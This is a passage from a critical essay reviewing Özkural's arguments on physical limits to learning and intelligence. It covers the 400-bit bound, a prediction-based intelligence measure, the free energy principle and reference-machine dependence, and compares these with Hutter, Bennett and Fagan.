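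In the working paper, Özkural also says that this theorem supports his link between energy and the volume of computation. However, the theorem is about energy multiplied by time, so a computer with twice as long to finish needs only half the energy. The speed limit itself is also open to question. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes quantum systems whose computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the calculation gets longer. He argues that a true speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

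The other misquoted limit concerns a kilogram of matter. The working paper attributes to Lloyd a one-kilogram "black-hole computer" that performs 10^51 operations on 10^31 bits. Lloyd's figure is 5.4 × 10^50 operations *per second*, and the 10^31 bits belong to a different machine, a one-litre "ultimate laptop" whose matter has turned into radiation at over half a billion degrees. A kilogram compressed into a black hole would store only 3.8 × 10^16 bits and would evaporate in about 10^(−19) seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Even with one error in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to shed heat at 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun.

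### The 400-bit figure

Özkural does derive one number, from an estimate by Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002). Lloyd multiplied the energy of all the matter in the observable universe by the universe's age and divided by the reduced Planck constant. He found that this matter could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. Özkural sets the volume of one run of π\* to a single unit and requires the whole search to fit within this budget:

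2^(H(μ)+1) ≤ 10^120

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives H(μ) + 1 ≤ 120 × 3.322, or 398.6, so H(μ) can be at most 397.6 bits.

It is unclear what the single unit is. If it is one operation, π\* has to do its entire job in that operation. A more realistic 10^15 operations per run would lower the limit by 50 bits. In a footnote, Özkural admits that the assumption is unrealistic but defends it by noting that a computer or a brain has a volume of roughly a cubic metre. But then the unit is a cubic metre-second, and he should compare the search with the universe's volume multiplied by its age. That is about 10^96 such units, which gives a limit of just under 320 bits. Because the limit is logarithmic, even enormous changes in the assumptions move it by less than a hundred bits.

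In the working paper, Özkural wrote that a source of more than about 400 bits "would have been impossible to discover" without prior information, but in Part II he says only that its discovery is "unguaranteed". Only the later wording follows from the derivation, which uses an upper bound on the computation Levin search needs. This bound shows that the search will finish within the budget if the source is simple enough, but not that it will fail otherwise. To prove that discovery is impossible, Özkural would need a lower bound on the computation needed by every possible way of learning. He gives a lower bound only for Levin search, and that bound is the faulty left-hand inequality.

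### Learning more than 400 bits

The figure looks high compared with what Levin search could achieve on real hardware. Reilly and Lloyd put the combined speed of all the world's electronic computers at about 10^21 operations per second. In twelve days, these computers could perform 10^27 operations. If each run took only one operation, that would be enough to guarantee learning a source of about 89 bits, the length of eleven characters of text. A thousand times more computing would add ten bits. Transistors working at Landauer's limit would add about 15 bits for the same energy.

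Faster hardware alone, then, will not produce a superintelligence by blind search through programs. AI developers instead train neural networks by adjusting many numbers at once, using information about how each one affects the error. Özkural's bounds do not apply to this kind of training.

A better algorithm can also raise the figure. In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer can find one item among N in about √N steps, so searching all programs of H bits takes about 2^(H/2) steps instead of 2^H. With 10^27 steps, it could search all programs of about 179 bits, and with 10^120, nearly 800 bits. This is arguably the fairer calculation, since Lloyd's 10^120 operations are quantum operations. Four hundred bits is therefore not a physical limit on what a superintelligence could discover, even by blind search. The number of steps still grows exponentially with H, because no quantum algorithm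 can do much better than Grover's when it can only test candidates.

Some sources far above either figure are easy to learn. A source that repeats the same random 1,000-bit string forever has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so Özkural's bound on the search is more than 10^300 operations. Yet a program that repeats whatever bit came 1,000 bits ago predicts every bit correctly after one pass through the string. If this program takes 30 bits, Levin search can find it after about a billion trials, as long as programs can read the past data. The machine needs no prior information about the string, so this is a counterexample to the working paper's "impossible".

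In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007), Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber give a similar example, where the data are one random-looking image shown repeatedly. The usual bound allows about six million errors, but Solomonoff's predictor makes only a few. They prove that its future errors depend mainly on the complexity of the source *given* the data so far. In this example, that complexity drops to almost nothing after one image. A superintelligence could likewise learn billions of bits of facts just by reading them, but it would need exponential time and energy to find regularities that it has to guess.

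Guessing in stages also takes far fewer trials. Suppose a source takes 400 bits to describe, but a learner can find it in 20 steps of 20 bits each and can tell after each step whether that part is right. The learner needs at most 20 × 2^20, or about 2 × 10^7, trials, compared with 2^400, or about 10^120, to guess all the bits at once. Another 20 steps would only double the number of trials. Özkural takes the 400-bit figure as evidence that this incremental learning is important, as Solomonoff and Schmidhuber had already stressed. In effect, whatever the learner has already found gets a short code, so the next step needs few additional bits.

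A pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Its author argues that a system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it got from somewhere, so nothing goes instantly from knowing nothing to being superintelligent, though this doesn't rule out superintelligence. One commenter objects that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from the rules alone and became stronger than every earlier chess program. Replying to a similar point, the author says that a Go program gets its good moves from patterns it has accumulated over a huge number of games. This fits the calculation above. AlphaZero began with no human games to learn from, but every game it played gave it information about which moves were better, so it never had to find its whole strategy at once.

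Some problems don't give this kind of feedback. A guess at a 400-bit encryption key that is right in 399 places may look no better than one that is wrong in every place. If guessing is the only way to find the key, a superintelligence with an ordinary computer would need around 2^400 trials, as many as anyone else.

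## A physical measure of intelligence and whether it has a maximum

To find out how intelligent a machine could be, Özkural needs a way of scoring intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the best-known formal measure. It rests on an informal definition that they drew from a survey of earlier ones: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes actions and receives observations and numerical rewards in return. The rewards define the goal, so an environment for chess might pay 1 for a win. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1. The score of an agent π is then

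Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−H(μ)) × V(μ, π) over all computable environments μ

where V(μ, π) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and H(μ) is μ's complexity, as before. Simple environments count for most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because it plays only chess and fails to exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off gets a higher one.

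The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI predicts with an extension of Solomonoff's method, considers every possible future, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

In his 2015 drafts, Özkural objected that rewards are "originally biological concepts" and distract from the mathematical core of intelligence. By Part III, his main objection is that reward has no physical unit. He adds that the measure seems to exclude AI systems that are not agents, such as expert systems and search algorithms.

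### Goodness of fit in place of reward

In Part III, Özkural defines intelligence as the capability of a mechanism, meaning any physical machine, to solve prediction problems. He keeps the shape of Legg and Hutter's formula but replaces the reward with Ψ, the goodness of fit from operator induction:

Υ_O(π) = the sum of 2^(−H(μ)) × Ψ(μ, π) over all possible sources μ in the observable universe

Here Ψ(μ, π) is the combined weight of the programs that the machine π finds to explain question-and-answer pairs from μ.

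This does not solve the problem of units, because Ψ is a sum of products of probabilities and has no unit either. The formula also contains no time or energy, so a machine that finds a set of programs in a second gets the same score as one that takes a century and uses far more energy. Özkural remarks only that the amount of computing a machine does will limit its Ψ.

Legg and Hutter would not object to the omission, since they consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. But Özkural wants to know how much intelligence physics allows, so he needs to know what resources a given score requires. He could have used Part II's energy bounds for this, but he didn't.

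The score also depends on how many question-and-answer pairs the machine sees, which Özkural doesn't specify. Each new answer multiplies a program's weight by the probability that the program gave it. If the source is random, Ψ therefore shrinks towards zero, however good the predictions are. For example, suppose a fair coin has a 10-bit program and a source without any randomness has a 50-bit program. After 100 pairs, the right program's weight is 2^(−110) for the coin and still 2^(−50) for the other source. Multiplying by 2^(−H(μ)) gives 2^(−120) and 2^(−100), so mastering the second source adds about a million times more to the score. After only ten pairs, mastering the coin adds far more, 2^(−30) against 2^(−100). Özkural could avoid this by scoring how far a machine's predictions fall short of the source's own probabilities. His formula also penalises complexity twice, once in 2^(−H(μ))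 and again inside Ψ.

Özkural notes that an oracle machine that performed operator induction exactly would get the highest score. Such a machine is a hypercomputer, which Part I rules out. For any fixed amount of data, an ordinary computer can get as close to the oracle's score as we like, given enough time. The measure therefore has a ceiling that no machine can reach, and the formula sets no lower one. Özkural never specifies the limits on matter and time, such as a kilogram and a year, that a *physical* maximum would require.

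In both 2015 drafts, Özkural warns that the measure is "a very loose definition" because it assumes unrestricted access to every source and ignores how far away the sources are and how they are distributed. He says programs on Earth surely have a different distribution from programs in intergalactic space. Part III omits this warning, but it still applies because the formula is essentially the same. The weight 2^(−H(μ)) depends on how simple a source is, not on whether the machine could ever encounter it. A machine that predicts weather and speech very well could therefore score lower than one that is good only at predicting simple sources in distant galaxies.

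### Choosing actions by prediction

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict, so Özkural needs to show that prediction is enough. Proposition 1 of Part III states that one can reduce a reward-seeking agent to operator induction. The agent uses a record of its past observations, rewards and actions to build question-and-answer pairs for training, one for each step i after the first and each step j from i onwards. The question contains the history before step i, the action at step i, and the numbers i and j. The answer is the total reward from step i to step j. A record of 1,000 steps gives 499,500 pairs. The agent learns from these to predict total reward, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Özkural concludes that the agent's intelligence comes from the induction, arguing that picking the largest number requires no intelligence.

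However, each question includes only one action, so the prediction assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the past. Suppose that action A always yields 3, while action B leads to a second choice among ten moves, one of which yields 10 and the rest nothing. If the agent chose among these moves at random while gathering its data, the average reward after B was 0.1 × 10 = 1. The agent therefore predicts 1 for B and 3 for A, and keeps choosing A. Yet B is better, because the agent can tell from the same data which second move yields 10. If it tried B again, it would predict 10 for that move, take it, and begin to raise its prediction for B.

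Legg and Hutter describe a simple agent that avoids this mistake. When it looks two steps ahead, it assumes that it will choose the second action to get the most reward, so it would value B at 10. Özkural could get the same result by putting a whole plan into each question instead of a single action, but the agent would then have to search through 10^20 plans if it had ten moves at each of 20 steps. In chess, predicting the position after a given move is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the move. So an agent's intelligence doesn't always come only from induction. Özkural discusses a design by Schmidhuber in which one module learns a model of the world and another searches for the best plan, but Özkural's measure covers only the first module.

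### The free energy principle

Özkural prefers a different kind of agent, one that preserves itself and has no reward at all. He takes it from the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A living thing survives only while it stays within a narrow range of states, so it must avoid sensations that would be improbable for a healthy creature of its kind. The theory calls this improbability surprise. The creature can't calculate it directly, because it depends on causes that the creature can't see. It can calculate a quantity called free energy:

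free energy = surprise + the error in the creature's beliefs about the hidden causes

The error is never negative, so surprise cannot exceed free energy. A creature can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting. Someone who expects to be warm but feels a draught can improve their beliefs by concluding that a window is open, then change the sensation by closing it. Free energy attracts Özkural because Friston and two colleagues said they had used it to solve a standard control problem, getting an underpowered car up a hill, without any notion of reward.

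Theorem 1 of Part III states that minimising free energy is equivalent to operator induction, with the creature's internal states as the questions and its sensations as the answers. Özkural starts from a simplified form of Friston's objective, which is to minimise the entropy of the internal states plus the entropy of the sensations given those states. He then takes the negative logarithm of a program's weight in operator induction:

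−log₂ ψ = the program's length − log₂(the probability it gave to the answers)

The proof shows that both objectives add a penalty for the model to a penalty for whatever the model fails to predict. Özkural acknowledges that the proof "merely establishes model equivalence" and does not explain how to compute anything.

Even the equivalence is loose. The entropy of the internal states measures how much they vary, whereas a program's length measures how hard that one program is to describe. A brain frozen in a single intricate state would have zero entropy but a long description. Özkural also gives a refined objective that uses algorithmic complexity instead of entropy, and says that minimising it is exactly operator induction, but this replaces Friston's quantities with Solomonoff's. In operator induction, the questions are also fixed and the system looks for a program, whereas Friston's creature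 adjusts its own internal states, which Özkural treats as the questions. The April 2015 draft used almost the same algebra with blank questions, so the algebra hardly constrains what the questions should be.

The proof also leaves open how such an agent would act. Özkural expects it to be curious, exploring its surroundings to reduce its prediction errors, but he doesn't derive this. The agent could also make its sensations predictable by sitting in a dark, silent room. A designer could give it a reason to leave by building in an expectation of food and warmth, which would make hunger surprising. But that expectation would act as a goal, and so serve as the utility function that Özkural hoped to avoid.

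### How much the reference machine matters

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that scores on Legg and Hutter's measure depend entirely on the reference machine. For any computable behavior, they construct a universal machine that can make AIXI follow it. To make AIXI do nothing, for example, the machine gives a large prior weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but pays zero reward forever after any other action. AIXI will then do nothing as long as it expects even a small reward for doing so. It never learns that other actions wouldn't end its rewards, because it would have to try one to find out.

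So an AIXI built on the wrong machine can score as close to the minimum as we like when measured on the original machine. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum on some machine.

Özkural's physical criterion may not exclude these machines. It rejects a machine that has to store a million useless bits, but Leike and Hutter's machines can be compact. If the smallest reward that keeps AIXI following the favoured behaviour is a thousandth of the maximum, their machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. To imitate theirs, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, the reward threshold and the favoured behaviour, and a behaviour such as "do nothing" is easy to describe.

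The trick does not work on a pure predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the data can correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter point out that for computable sequences without randomness, a change of machine alters the number of errors by at most a constant. They also give an intermediate example, in which AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A bad prior can make it get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. But if AIXI cares only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment cannot affect it, and it predicts well. By measuring prediction, Özkural avoids the most damaging part of their result.

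Özkural's scores still depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose one predictor predicts only source a well, another predicts only source b well, and neither source is random. If a takes 10 bits to describe and b takes 20, the predictors score about 2^(−20) and 2^(−40), so the first score is about a million times higher. On a machine where the two lengths are reversed, the second predictor leads by the same factor. Legg and Hutter admit that such reversals can happen with their own measure, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Özkural would have to rely on the universe as his reference machine, and that proposal has all the difficulties already described.

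### Other answers about the upper limit

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) argues that intelligence has an upper bound, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, machines would soon play perfectly and could not improve further, however fast they became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end is infeasible, so programs can improve indefinitely without reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world may resemble chess in this respect.

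Even if the score is bounded, progress near the top can still matter. If I is a score between 0 and 1, we could report 1/(1 − I) instead, so that 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter doubts that this rescaling would reflect a real intelligence explosion, but he notes that a tiny advantage might decide which of two agents survives. He also doubts that humans are close to the bound, but can't rule it out.

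Hutter's later work with Leike weakens this bound, since AIXI is the best agent only relative to a chosen machine. Leike and Hutter also show that computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score on that machine. An agent could store AIXI's first actions in a table, and if the table covered enough steps, the remaining rewards would hardly matter. AIXI's incomputability therefore doesn't keep physical machines a fixed distance below the maximum, although no general procedure could work out what to put in the table. Resources are the tighter limit, since a table for 100 steps needs about 10^30 entries even with just two possible inputs per step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly warns that the growth of self-improving AI might level off well below the limits of intelligence itself.

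In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) takes Leike and Hutter's result as a sign of a deeper mistake. What software does depends on the hardware that runs it, so he regards any claim about the intelligence of software alone as subjective. He instead describes an agent by its "vocabulary", the finite set of facts that its body can register or bring about. Among the rules that fit its experience, the agent should choose the weakest, the one that rules out the least. "Turn whatever handle the door has" is weaker than "turn the brass handle" and works on more doors. Bennett's upper bound on intelligence is the weakest correct rule in the best possible vocabulary. No physical system can reach it, because that vocabulary includes every possible fact. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists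 have supposed.

The argument does not support the word "safer". Bennett gives no figure for how far below the bound a physical system must stay, and a system could be far below it and still far above any human. His claim to objectivity is also doubtful. Weak rules are the best choice in his theory because he treats all tasks as equally likely, but what counts as a separate task depends on how one divides the world into states. This division affects his results much as the choice of reference machine affects AIXI's.

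The most physical of these proposals is by Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as

χ = W / I

where W is the work that an agent brings about in its environment, beyond what would have happened anyway, and I is the amount of information that it processes irreversibly, for instance by erasing it. This has a unit, joules per nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and so meets Özkural's original demand. It also respects the physics of computing better than Part II does, because it counts irreversible steps and not all operations.

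But it is a strange measure of intelligence. Suppose a thermostat erases one bit and thereby turns on a one-kilowatt heater for an hour. This brings about 3.6 million joules of work, so the thermostat scores about 5 million joules per nat. A computer that erases 10^20 bits while proving a theorem, and has no other effect, scores close to zero. Fagan also offers a version that counts only work towards a chosen goal, but if the goal is a warm room, the thermostat still scores very high. The score also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary, since we could include the heater or the power station. Fagan proposes choosing the boundary that maximizes the agent's measured efficiency.

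His definition sets no maximum. An agent that does the same work while erasing half as much information doubles its score, so the score can grow without limit as the erased information approaches zero, where it is undefined. Fagan found a physical unit by measuring efficiency, which Legg and Hutter deliberately left out of their definition of intelligence.
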